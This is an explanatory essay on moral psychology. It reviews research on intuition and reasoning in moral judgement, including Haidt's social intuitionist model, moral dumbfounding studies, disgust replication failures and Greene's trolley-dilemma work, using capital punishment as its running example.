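# Do People Reason Rationally About Contested Moral Questions?

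## What is being claimed, and what would count as reasoning rationally?

Moral psychologists study how people come to judge actions and policies as right or wrong, and they have long disagreed about the part reasoning plays. On questions that divide a society, such as abortion, capital punishment or eating meat, both sides offer arguments. Many psychologists think people reach their views on these questions through intuition and group loyalty and argue mainly to defend them afterwards, contrary to the natural assumption that the arguments led them there.

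Capital punishment is a convenient case for examining the idea because pollsters have asked Americans about it since 1936 and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s. In Gallup's latest poll, 49 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty for convicted murderers, the first figure below half since 1971 (Jones 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). Another 45 per cent opposed it, and support had peaked at 80 per cent in 1994 (Miller 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). A few months earlier, the Pew Research Center found 66 per cent in favour and 32 per cent against (Oliphant and Cerda 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*). Pew polls mostly online, while Gallup uses the telephone.

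### A question of fact and a question of value

"Should the state execute murderers?" combines at least two questions. One is the factual question of whether the death penalty deters murder better than the usual alternative, a very long prison sentence. Another is the value question of whether a state may kill a person as punishment at all. Homicide figures could in principle answer the factual question, but they can't answer the value question by themselves.

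In practice, homicide figures haven't answered even the factual question of whether the death penalty deters murder. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American studies, some of which found that executions saved many lives and others that they led to more murders. It judged the studies "not informative" in either direction. None took account of how severely states punish the murderers they do not execute. Nor did any credibly explain how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution, which is hard even for researchers to calculate because states had executed only 15 per cent of the people sentenced to death since 1976. The report did not address the moral arguments.

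Those arguments mostly start from one of two ideas about punishment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* calls consequentialist and retributivist. Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, and retributivists by what the offender deserves. Immanuel Kant was a very pure retributivist. In a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Extended Examples*, he imagines the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and insists that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. There is no society left to protect, so deterrence can't be the reason. A deterrence study, however good, would give Kant no reason to change his mind, though it might settle the matter for a strict consequentialist.

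Ordinary opinion falls somewhere in between. In Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race and ethnicity*, half of the death penalty's supporters say it deters serious crime, so many of the rest must favour it for other reasons. Even among opponents, 17 per cent think it deters serious crime.

Still, people's moral and factual beliefs are more closely linked than logic requires. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* describes a survey on four disputed issues, including capital punishment. The more strongly people thought a practice was wrong *even if it worked*, the less they believed that it worked. The respondents were 1,567 visitors to a website about moral psychology, according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, so they were not a representative sample of the public. The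 link may also have an innocent explanation, that people condemn the death penalty because they think it is useless and fail to separate the two judgments when they answer. So Liu and Ditto ran an experiment in which people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently right or that it is inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits. Readers' moral views moved towards the essay's position, and so did their beliefs about whether executions prevent crime and how often innocent people are executed. The innocent explanation doesn't easily account for this, although readers might have guessed that a writer so sure of the morals also had the facts on their side.

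The two parts do come apart under some kinds of pressure. Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, gave 405 people recruited online either statistics against the death penalty or arguments that support for it clashed with their other beliefs. The statistics lowered support more, and they shifted beliefs about deterrence and cost more than they shifted the wish for retribution. That is roughly what one would expect if people treat retribution as a matter of value. (The statistical text called the studies that find deterrence "fundamentally flawed" and cited experts who reject deterrence, which goes further than the National Research Council's committee was willing to go.)

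### Four claims

The debate over reason's role in moral judgement goes back at least to the eighteenth century. David Hume argued that we can learn by reasoning that an act will kill many innocent people, but that this gives us no motive to refrain unless we already care about them. Kant replied that any rational agent can work out what is right by asking whether they could will everyone to act on the same rule. In the later twentieth century most moral psychologists were closer to Kant. The most influential, Lawrence Kohlberg, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and ranked their answers in six stages by the sophistication of the reasoning. Kohlberg thought that people make moral judgements by reasoning consciously in language, and that sympathy could only contribute to that reasoning.

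The turn to intuition came around 2001, when the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published a long attack on this rationalist picture. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, compared the ordinary moral reasoner to a lawyer building a case, where the rationalists had seen a judge looking for the truth. Haidt's article brings together four claims that later writers often run into one:

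- People reach a verdict first and look for reasons afterwards.
- People bend evidence to suit the side they are already on.
- People take their positions from their group.
- Arguments rarely change anyone's mind.

These four claims can be true or false independently. Someone might adopt a party's line on the death penalty because they have good reason to trust the party on crime, without distorting any evidence. Someone else might judge by instinct and yet be easy to persuade. This is possible in Haidt's "social intuitionist model", where one person's argument can move another by triggering a new intuition. An experiment that supports one of the claims may therefore have no bearing on the other three.

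Evidence for any of these claims is also harder to get than it looks. In 1991 the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and people who think it begins later generally don't. Turiel's group took this to show that factual assumptions shape moral judgements. Haidt pointed out that the correlation fits the reverse explanation equally well, in which a gut feeling against abortion leads people to believe that life begins at conception. Interviews and surveys alone can't show which explanation is right, so much of the later work is experimental.

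### Intuition, deliberation and the goals behind them

Psychologists use "moral intuition" to mean a verdict that appears in the mind at once, without any awareness of the steps that led to it. A person hears that a guard has beaten a prisoner, for example, and it seems wrong. Moral reasoning, or deliberation, is conscious and takes steps, as when a juror goes through the evidence, asks what the defendant intended and compares the case with others. Both are forms of cognition, and they differ in speed, effort and whether the person can observe the process as well as its result. Haidt therefore warns against equating intuition with emotion and deliberation with thought.

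A dual-process theory explains judgement by two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and controlled. The two can run at the same time and reach different answers. Haidt thinks that the slow process mostly serves the fast one, while the psychologist Joshua Greene has linked the two to different kinds of moral verdict.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as "reasoning". Haidt requires that at least a few of the steps be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003, revised) also reserves the word for explicit thinking in search of a well-supported answer, but allows that people may "reason tacitly" in much the same way. It adds that Hume, a supposed opponent of moral reasoning, defined reasoning very narrowly and had plenty to say about how people correct their moral perspective. Anyone who counts unconscious inference as reasoning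 will find much more of it in everyday moral life than Haidt does.

Whether slow thinking is fair depends partly on the thinker's goal. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular conclusion. Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. In one simulated murder trial, participants who expected to have to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to the evidence they heard first. Telling participants about this requirement only after they had seen the evidence made no difference, presumably because they had already taken the evidence in carelessly.

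Directional goals influence how people search for reasons. A student who wants to believe that they will do well remembers past successes more readily than failures, and may build a theory about why their personality suits academic life. But in Kunda's account people can't believe just anything they like, because they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When they can't construct one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Critics in the 1970s had already argued that every supposed case of wishful reasoning could be explained without wishes, because people were drawing the conclusion that seemed most plausible given their existing beliefs.

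### Three standards

Whether people reason rationally depends on what rationality requires. Three standards are modest enough for nearly everyone to accept and specific enough to test: responding to evidence and arguments, treating like cases alike, and ignoring morally irrelevant features.

For factual beliefs, responding to evidence has an exact form. On the view that Joyce (2003) describes in *Bayes' theorem*, the laws of probability govern rational belief, and new evidence should change a belief by a fixed rule. Write the belief as odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

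new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the death penalty deters murder, which is odds of 3:7. They then see evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so their odds should double to 6:7, which is a probability of 6/13, or about 0.46. They should be noticeably less sceptical, but should still think the claim slightly more likely false than true.

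A second person who starts at 0.8 has odds of 4:1, which the same evidence raises to 8:1, or about 0.89. Both have responded perfectly and they still disagree. So persistent disagreement is not in itself a sign of irrationality, and neither is remaining unconvinced by strong evidence. In a medical example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a disease affects one person in 200, and a positive test is about fifty times as likely in the sick as in the healthy. Someone who tests positive still has only about a one in five chance of being ill. The rule does forbid changing a belief in the opposite direction to the evidence, or changing it when the evidence favours neither side. If the deterrence studies are as uninformative as the National Research Council's committee judged, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and reading them should barely change anyone's view. Yet 55 per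 cent of Republicans and 25 per cent of Democrats told Pew that the death penalty deters serious crime. Studies that uninformative can't justify the gap, though more general beliefs about how people respond to threats might.

Running this calculation on homicide data cannot show whether the state may kill, so the other two standards matter more for that question. Treating like cases alike means that a reason that counts in one case must count in similar ones, unless there is a relevant difference. Miske and colleagues used an argument of this type. Some people favour execution because they believe it costs less than life imprisonment, but people do not generally think that money should decide who lives. Anyone who holds both views has to find a relevant difference between the cases or give up the cost argument.

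The remaining standard is that judgements should not depend on irrelevant features, such as a defendant's race or the order in which a psychologist presents two stories. Order does affect people's judgements of moral scenarios, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that it affects professional philosophers too. Death penalty polls may provide another example. When Pew asked the same question by telephone and online at nearly the same times in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. It is unclear whether the telephone changes people's judgements, which would violate the standard, or only what they are willing to tell a stranger.

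Nobody seriously thinks that order or the telephone has moral weight. But people do disagree about whether it matters morally that a killer was seventeen, or that a death was a side effect of an act and not its aim. They will therefore disagree about which cases are alike, and a psychologist who calls one of them inconsistent has taken a side in the moral dispute. The standards are safest to apply where both sides would accept the charge of inconsistency.

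### How people judge and how they ought to

Even if all four sceptical claims were true, it would not follow that people ought to judge in that way, any more than common mistakes in arithmetic change the right answer to a sum. Haidt says at the outset that the thesis is about how people actually make moral judgements, not how they ought to, and cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions in public policy can have disastrous results.

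The inference also fails in the other direction. If someone opposes the death penalty because of a gut feeling, it does not follow that the death penalty is right, or even that the feeling is a poor guide. The second conclusion requires separate evidence that such feelings are unreliable on questions of this kind.

Psychology may still have some bearing on how people should reason. Some philosophers hold that a moral theory should be usable by the people it is meant to guide, and that a theory requiring calculations beyond ordinary human ability would therefore be defective. John Stuart Mill faced this problem with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. He conceded that people generally can't calculate those consequences, but thought the rules of thumb humanity has built up over its history would guide them well enough.

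## Do people judge first and find their reasons afterwards?

The claim that people reach a moral verdict first and look for reasons afterwards is famous largely because of a short story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling in France on summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide to have sex because they think it would be fun. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and the secret makes them feel closer. The question is whether they did anything wrong.

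According to Haidt, most people immediately say that the siblings did something wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention the risk of inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story rules this out. Many end up admitting that they can't explain their verdict but still say they know the act was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. If people condemned the siblings because of the reasons they gave, we would expect them to stop condemning them once those reasons failed, but most don't.

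### The social intuitionist model

Haidt's explanation, the social intuitionist model, has six "links", or processes that lead from a situation to a verdict, from a verdict to reasons, or from one person's judgement to another's. In the model, most moral judgement and reasoning happens through four of them.

Someone hears about Julie and Mark and feels at once that they did wrong. This is the intuitive judgement link. When a psychologist asks why, the person searches for arguments that support the verdict they already have, which is the post hoc reasoning link. They may then put those arguments to a friend, which Haidt calls the reasoned persuasion link. He thinks the arguments seldom change the friend's mind and that, when they do, they work by triggering a new intuition rather than by logic. The friend may also come to condemn the siblings without hearing any argument, simply because someone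 they like does. In this social persuasion link, other people's verdicts often change what a person privately thinks, as well as what they are willing to say.

The other two links let people reason their way to a verdict on their own. In the reasoned judgement link, a person uses logic to override an intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. A strong intuition may persist, so that the person says one thing but still feels another. In the private reflection link, thinking about a case sets off a second intuition that conflicts with the first, often because the thinker imagines being in someone else's position. Someone who pictures the fetus may feel that abortion is wrong, then picture the woman and feel that it is right. They might go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one side feels right.

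Four of the six links in Haidt's model involve reasoning, and he thinks three of those can change a judgement. But he claims, as a description of how people judge, that their private reasoning rarely causes their own verdicts. This makes the model harder to refute than it first looks, because if an argument changes someone's mind, Haidt can reply that it did so by triggering an intuition. A critic has to show something more specific, such as that people's verdicts depend on reasons they already hold.

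### Haidt's four grounds

Haidt argues first from how quickly people evaluate things. They react to words, faces and photographs as good or bad within about a quarter of a second, and the impressions they form from five seconds of someone's behaviour are almost the same as those they form after long observation. Haidt thinks people probably make moral judgments in a similar way, and that psychologists missed this because of how they studied moral judgment. In a standard interview, a stranger challenges the participant's answer at every turn ("what if Heinz didn't love his wife?"), which forces far more reasoning than people do when they gossip.

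He also points to people's motives. In one experiment, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner, and who knew the partner's views, shifted towards those views before the conversation began. People also defend beliefs that are part of how they see themselves, by the kind of one-sided search that Kunda described. Haidt grants that people can reason impartially if they have time, want to be accurate, have no earlier verdict to defend and have nothing social at stake. He thinks these conditions are common in experiments with hypothetical dilemmas and rare in real disputes.

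The third ground is that people are bad at explaining their own behaviour. In a 1966 experiment, participants took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that they thought would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. Those who took the pill tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed their symptoms on it. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The rest offered other explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a teenager had got him used to shocks. Haidt thinks people explain their moral verdicts in the same way, by picking a plausible reason from those their culture provides. Young children, for instance, often say an act is wrong because the person will get punished. Yet the same children say hitting is wrong even if nobody punishes it, so punishment can't be their real reason. They may just be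 repeating what adults have told them.

His last argument is about how people behave. Psychopaths know the rules and can foresee the suffering they cause, but don't care about it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the bridge of the nose, solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally, but make disastrous decisions in their own lives and show no bodily response to disturbing pictures. Scores on moral reasoning tests predict good behaviour only weakly once researchers allow for intelligence.

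These grounds don't all support the same conclusion. The evidence about psychopaths suggests that feeling moves people to act, which could be true even if reasoning produced most of their verdicts. The experiments on first impressions and electric shocks are not about morality. Haidt acknowledges this and presents the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact. More direct evidence came from interviews about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating one's dead dog. Americans and Brazilians usually condemned these acts while agreeing that nobody was hurt, and how much the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than any harm they saw in it. Julie and Mark became the best-known case of this kind.

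### Did readers believe the story?

Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described the original study of Julie and Mark in a 2000 manuscript that they never published in a journal. They interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. An interviewer played devil's advocate, answering each reason the students gave, mostly by reminding them that nobody had been harmed. The share of students who said the siblings' behaviour was OK rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent at the end. About two thirds still condemned it after hearing their reasons rebutted.

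Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the interviewer had silenced the students without convincing them. A student says that incest will damage the siblings' relationship, and the interviewer answers that no harm was done. A polite student might well take this as a rule of the exercise and stop mentioning harm without accepting that there was none.

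To test this, they first asked 24 undergraduates how believable they found four parts of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students could believe that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (a mean of 83). They doubted that the two would never have sex again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four below 40.

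Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could add their own reasons or pick from a list, which included actual harm, harm that could have happened, and having no strong reason but feeling that the act was wrong. The interviewer then ran through the facts of the story, stressing the consent, the contraception, the secrecy and the lack of regret, and concluded that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason (two of them before they had heard the counterargument). By the original standard these students were clearly dumbfounded. But all 21 answered on the last page of the booklet that they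 couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences.

When the interviewers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. About a third couldn't say why they had. Most of the others said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Ten students had also given reasons that had nothing to do with harm, such as that incest is immoral in itself. Shortly after the interviewer's speech, seven of those ten declared that they had no strong reason, although the speech had not argued against that kind of reason. The interview seems to have changed what students were willing to say much more than what they thought.

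Royzman and colleagues built a stricter test for dumbfounding, reasoning that dumbfounded people must lack a reason by their own standards. They surveyed 53 students three times over six weeks. The first survey asked for a verdict on Julie and Mark. The second, four weeks later, asked which of two principles the students identified with: that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or that it is inherently wrong even if it harms nobody. It also asked whether they could believe that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and that there would be no bad consequences. Students could count as dumbfounded only if they thought that harmless violations are acceptable and believed both statements about the siblings. Fourteen of the 53 met both conditions.

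The researchers interviewed the four of those 14 who had condemned Julie and Mark. One changed her verdict when she saw that her answers conflicted, and another gave up the principle. A third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth admitted the inconsistency and could not or would not resolve it. That left one dumbfounded person out of 53, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

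That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because 39 of the 53 students could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever their verdict. Four of the remaining 14 is not a negligible share, although 14 people are too few to settle much. A bigger difficulty is that the students gave their beliefs about harm four weeks after their verdicts, so the verdicts might have produced the beliefs. Haidt had raised the same objection to Turiel's study of abortion. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, and cite work by the psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues suggesting that people who see a wrong quickly infer that it did harm. But they argue that people who sincerely expect harm have a reason to condemn the act, however they came to expect it. This seems right, and it is a good answer to the claim that people condemn the siblings for no reason, but a much weaker one to Haidt's wider claim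 that the verdict comes first.

### The risk of harm

Even readers who accept that no harm came to Julie and Mark could still object that the two took a risk. People condemn drunk drivers who get home safely, because they might have killed someone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested this idea on several hundred Americans online. They used milder versions of the original stories, making Julie and Mark first cousins. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.64 for this story and 0.42 for one about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a donated corpse.

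This correlation can't show which belief came first, so a third experiment, with 636 people, was designed to change the sense of risk directly. Half of the participants read about three ways the act could have done harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The other half read about three irrelevant ways things could have gone differently, such as the trip being to Switzerland. Those who read about possible harms rated the wrongness of the cousins' behaviour at 5.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others rated it at 4.57. The ratings for the corpse story were 6.46 and 6.11.

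So people do respond to at least one relevant reason, but the differences are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary). Most people who read about Switzerland still thought the acts were wrong. A defender of Haidt could also say that the thought of Julie pregnant by her cousin sets off its own intuition, which would make this an example of the reasoned persuasion link.

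Stanley and colleagues also asked about feelings, and those results fit less well with the view that beliefs about harm fully explain condemnation. In five of the six stories they tested, condemnation correlated more strongly with disgust than with perceived risk. For Julie and Mark, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. In the study by Royzman and colleagues, however, disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the analysis controlled for whether people expected the relationship to suffer. The difference may come from what each team measured. Royzman's group asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, while Stanley's asked people how disgusted they were, and people who say that incest disgusts them may mainly mean that they strongly disapprove of it.

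### Agreeing with a reason and having one

The psychologist Cillian McHugh has led most of the work in defence of dumbfounding. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that Royzman's group counted people as having a reason whenever they agreed with one that the researchers supplied. In their example, two friends are deciding how to spend an afternoon. Pat doesn't want to swim, because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with John's reason, but it played no part in Pat's decision.

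They also complain that the final interviews in Royzman's study pressured people to look consistent, and that this pressure helped reduce the number of dumbfounded students from four to one. The complaint is fair, although helping people notice that their answers conflict is also an ordinary way to get them to think.

McHugh and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule for excluding people in their three studies. Participants counted as having a reason only if they agreed with it in a multiple-choice question and had also mentioned it in their own words after reading the story. After a series of counterarguments, participants were asked how Julie and Mark's behaviour could be wrong if it harmed nobody. They could answer "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" or "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason", and the second answer counted as dumbfounding.

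| Participants | Chose "can't think of a reason" | Among those left under Royzman's rule | Among those left under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

Nine people in the largest sample still count as dumbfounded even under Royzman's rule, though nobody interviewed them afterwards. McHugh and colleagues also found that in each study, more than half of those who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had agreed with a reason for condemning it. Agreeing with a principle on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the principle guides a person's judgement.

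Their further test is less convincing. To see whether people care about harm, they asked whether boxing is wrong, whether contact sports are wrong, and whether it is wrong for two people to do something that might hurt either of them. In the second study only one person out of 111 condemned all three, and McHugh and colleagues concluded that the verdicts on Julie and Mark can't be based on a general principle against harm. But hardly anyone thinks that every risk of harm makes an act wrong. A person can accept the risk of injury in rugby and still think Julie and Mark were wrong to risk ruining their family. McHugh and colleagues do allow that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

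Until 2023, researchers had looked for dumbfounding only in Western samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for it in students in China, young Indians, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Most participants answered questions about four stories. One was Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz and the stolen drug, and in another a character pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The other two involved incest and cannibalism. For the mixed group, the researchers replaced those two with less offensive stories about a broken promise to a dying mother and a family that eats its dead dog.

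Half of the 42 Chinese students who saw all four stories chose the "can't think of a reason" answer at least once, as did 49 per cent of the 181 Indians and 39 per cent of the 253 people in the mixed group. Each person had four chances to choose it, so these figures make dumbfounding look more common than it is for any one story. Rates for single stories ran from 9 per cent, for the broken promise, to 38 per cent among a further 123 Chinese students who read only the cannibalism story. Western studies by McHugh's group in 2017 had found rates between 11 and 25 per cent. Nearly all the new participants had links to a university, so they were not typical of their countries.

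The trolley story left more people in the Indian and mixed groups without a reason than any other story did, at 26 and 19 per cent. This is odd, because the character kills someone, and people who chose "can't think of a reason" can hardly have missed such an obvious objection. They may have meant that they had no reason strong enough to answer the argument on the screen, which defended the killing. If so, some people counted as dumbfounded did have reasons, and the true rate of dumbfounding is lower than the published one. McHugh and colleagues consider a version of this worry, that people might choose the answer because they doubt their own reasons, but think this unlikely because people seem to dislike admitting that they have none. Either way, most people in most of these studies gave a reason or saw nothing wrong, so dumbfounding looks like a real but minority response.

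### Does disgust make verdicts harsher?

If gut feelings produce moral verdicts, an unrelated feeling should be able to change them. Haidt reports that, in an early test, he and Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they saw a certain word, which was "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then read six mildly disgusting stories, each containing one of the two words, and judged the characters more harshly when the story contained their own word. *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (Wheatley and Haidt, 2005), the published version, added a story about a student council representative who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Some participants condemned even him, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something.

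A result like this would clearly show people failing to ignore irrelevant features, and psychologists soon found others. In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) reported four experiments that induced disgust with a bad smell, a filthy room, a memory of a disgusting experience or a disgusting film clip. People who felt disgust judged unrelated moral cases more severely, although in three of the experiments this depended on how much attention they usually paid to their bodily sensations.

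The effect of disgust on moral judgment has not held up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found a tiny average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones, the effect fell to −0.01. Schnall and colleagues replied that the average hides an effect in people who are most aware of their bodies. Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, repeated the experiment on recalled disgust with much larger samples and did not find the effect, even in those people.

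Landy and Goodwin found that disgust had the largest effects on moral judgement in experiments that used tastes and smells. In one of these, 57 students drank something bitter, sweet or neutral, and those who had the bitter drink made harsher moral judgements. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020) repeated this experiment in 11 samples with 1,137 people in total. The effects were smaller than in the original and statistically compatible with zero.

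These failures concern disgust from an unrelated source, such as a smell or a drink, and they undermine the idea that such disgust easily sways people's moral judgments. Disgust at incest itself might still play a part in people's verdicts on incest, as Stanley's correlations suggest. The failures are also little evidence against the idea of moral intuition, which Haidt distinguishes from emotion.

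### Reasoning that people don't notice

Stanley and colleagues argue that people can have a reason they can't state, contrary to what much of the dispute so far assumes. Incest is hard to think and talk about, and many people have never had to say what is wrong with it, so they may be sensitive to the risk of harm without being able to explain it to an experimenter.

There is some evidence that people follow moral principles they can't state. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave people pairs of cases that differed in one respect. People judged harm by action to be worse than harm by omission, and harm involving physical contact to be worse than harm without it. They could generally cite these differences when they explained their answers. They also judged harm intended as a means to a goal to be worse than harm foreseen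 as a side effect, but they generally failed to cite that difference.

Haidt would not call a process reasoning unless some of its steps were conscious. Either way, researchers can test whether people's verdicts respond to the facts of a case. Haidt suggested that one sign of post hoc reasoning is a verdict that stays the same when the facts change a great deal. A verdict that changes with the intention behind an act, or with the risk to other people, doesn't fit that description, even if the person can't explain the change. But psychologists can always invent a principle to fit a set of verdicts afterwards, so the idea of unconscious reasoning is most useful when it predicts verdicts on new cases.

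Conscious reasoning may also happen too early for an experiment to detect. A student who gives up meat after weeks of reading and argument may, ten years later, feel instant revulsion at a steak. A psychologist who timed the reaction would see only an intuition. Pizarro and Bloom raised a similar objection to Haidt in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003), and McHugh and colleagues accept that intuitions can form this way. In their account, judging an act wrong is like putting an object into a category. People can learn a rule deliberately, and applying it repeatedly in different situations makes it automatic. They think dumbfounding arises where this hasn't happened, as with taboos that people learn to condemn without discussing why.

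### Reasons that arrive late

Reasons that people find only after reaching a verdict may still be useful later. In *Rationalization Is Rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) notes that habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and that these carry useful information people can't access directly through conscious reasoning. When people act on instinct and then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, they are wrong about why they acted. But they may gain a true belief or a useful goal that they can apply elsewhere. Cushman calls this kind of invented explanation a useful fiction.

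The philosopher Jesse Summers (2017) makes a related case about morality in *Rationalizing Our Way into Moral Progress*. Someone who offers a principle as an excuse may later feel bound by it, because rationalization, unlike lying, can be sincere, and people want to be consistent with themselves. Suppose a man recoils from the idea of eating a dog and, when a friend asks why, says that it is wrong to kill an animal that can feel pain and fear. This was probably not what made him recoil, but once the friend points out that pigs feel pain and fear too, he has to find a relevant difference, change his diet or live with the contradiction.

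Rationalization can also make moral judgments worse. A man who dislikes foreigners and justifies the feeling with a theory about crime may then apply the theory to people he had never minded before. Cushman's argument depends on instincts and habits containing useful information, and Summers's depends on people minding their inconsistencies enough to act on them. It also helps to have a friend who points out the inconsistencies, which fits Haidt's view that moral reasoning works best between people.

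## Does slow thinking lead to different moral judgements from fast thinking?

In Haidt's model, slow thinking mostly finds reasons for verdicts that fast thinking has already reached. In Joshua Greene's theory, by contrast, fast and slow thinking often favour different answers to the same moral question, and the verdict depends on which of them prevails. If Greene is right, some moral disagreements may persist because one side has stronger gut reactions or because the other has thought harder.

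### The switch and the footbridge

Greene started from two cases that philosophers had argued over for decades. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say this is acceptable. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people say this is wrong, although in both cases one person dies and five live. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for problems that ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several others.

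A Kantian might say that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) challenge this explanation with a variant in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would come round and kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley uses that person as a means too, yet most people still approve. Greene's team thought people judge the cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction that the thought of hitting a switch doesn't.

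*Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (Greene, 2009) sets out the two-part theory that grew out of this. Automatic emotional responses drive "characteristically deontological" judgements, which reject the harm because the act itself is wrong. Controlled thinking drives "characteristically utilitarian" ones, which accept the harm because it saves more lives. The labels describe only the answers, so a person can refuse to push the stranger without knowing any deontological philosophy. The two parts need separate evidence, because emotional responses might produce the refusals even if the approvals took no extra mental effort.

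### Brain scans and a mistaken result

In the 2001 study, Greene's team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity. They ran two experiments with nine participants each, all of whom answered 60 questions. Some questions had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train when time is short. Others were moral but "impersonal", like the switch case or a question about keeping the money in a lost wallet. The rest were "personal", like the footbridge case or taking one person's organs to give to five others. The team counted a dilemma as personal if it involved serious bodily harm to particular people that didn't come from deflecting an existing threat.

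Three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active when people considered the personal dilemmas, and areas linked to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind, were less active. The team also timed the answers in the second experiment. They reasoned that anyone who approves of pushing the stranger must overcome an emotional reaction and should therefore answer slowly, much as people hesitate when naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. People did take longer to approve of personal harm than to disapprove of it.

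McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the timing result was an artefact of a few stories that had produced the whole difference. These stories described harms with no real benefit to anyone, so nearly everybody condemned the harms at once, which made disapproval look fast in general. When saving lives did conflict with avoiding harm, approvals and disapprovals took about equally long. Greene accepted this and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work".

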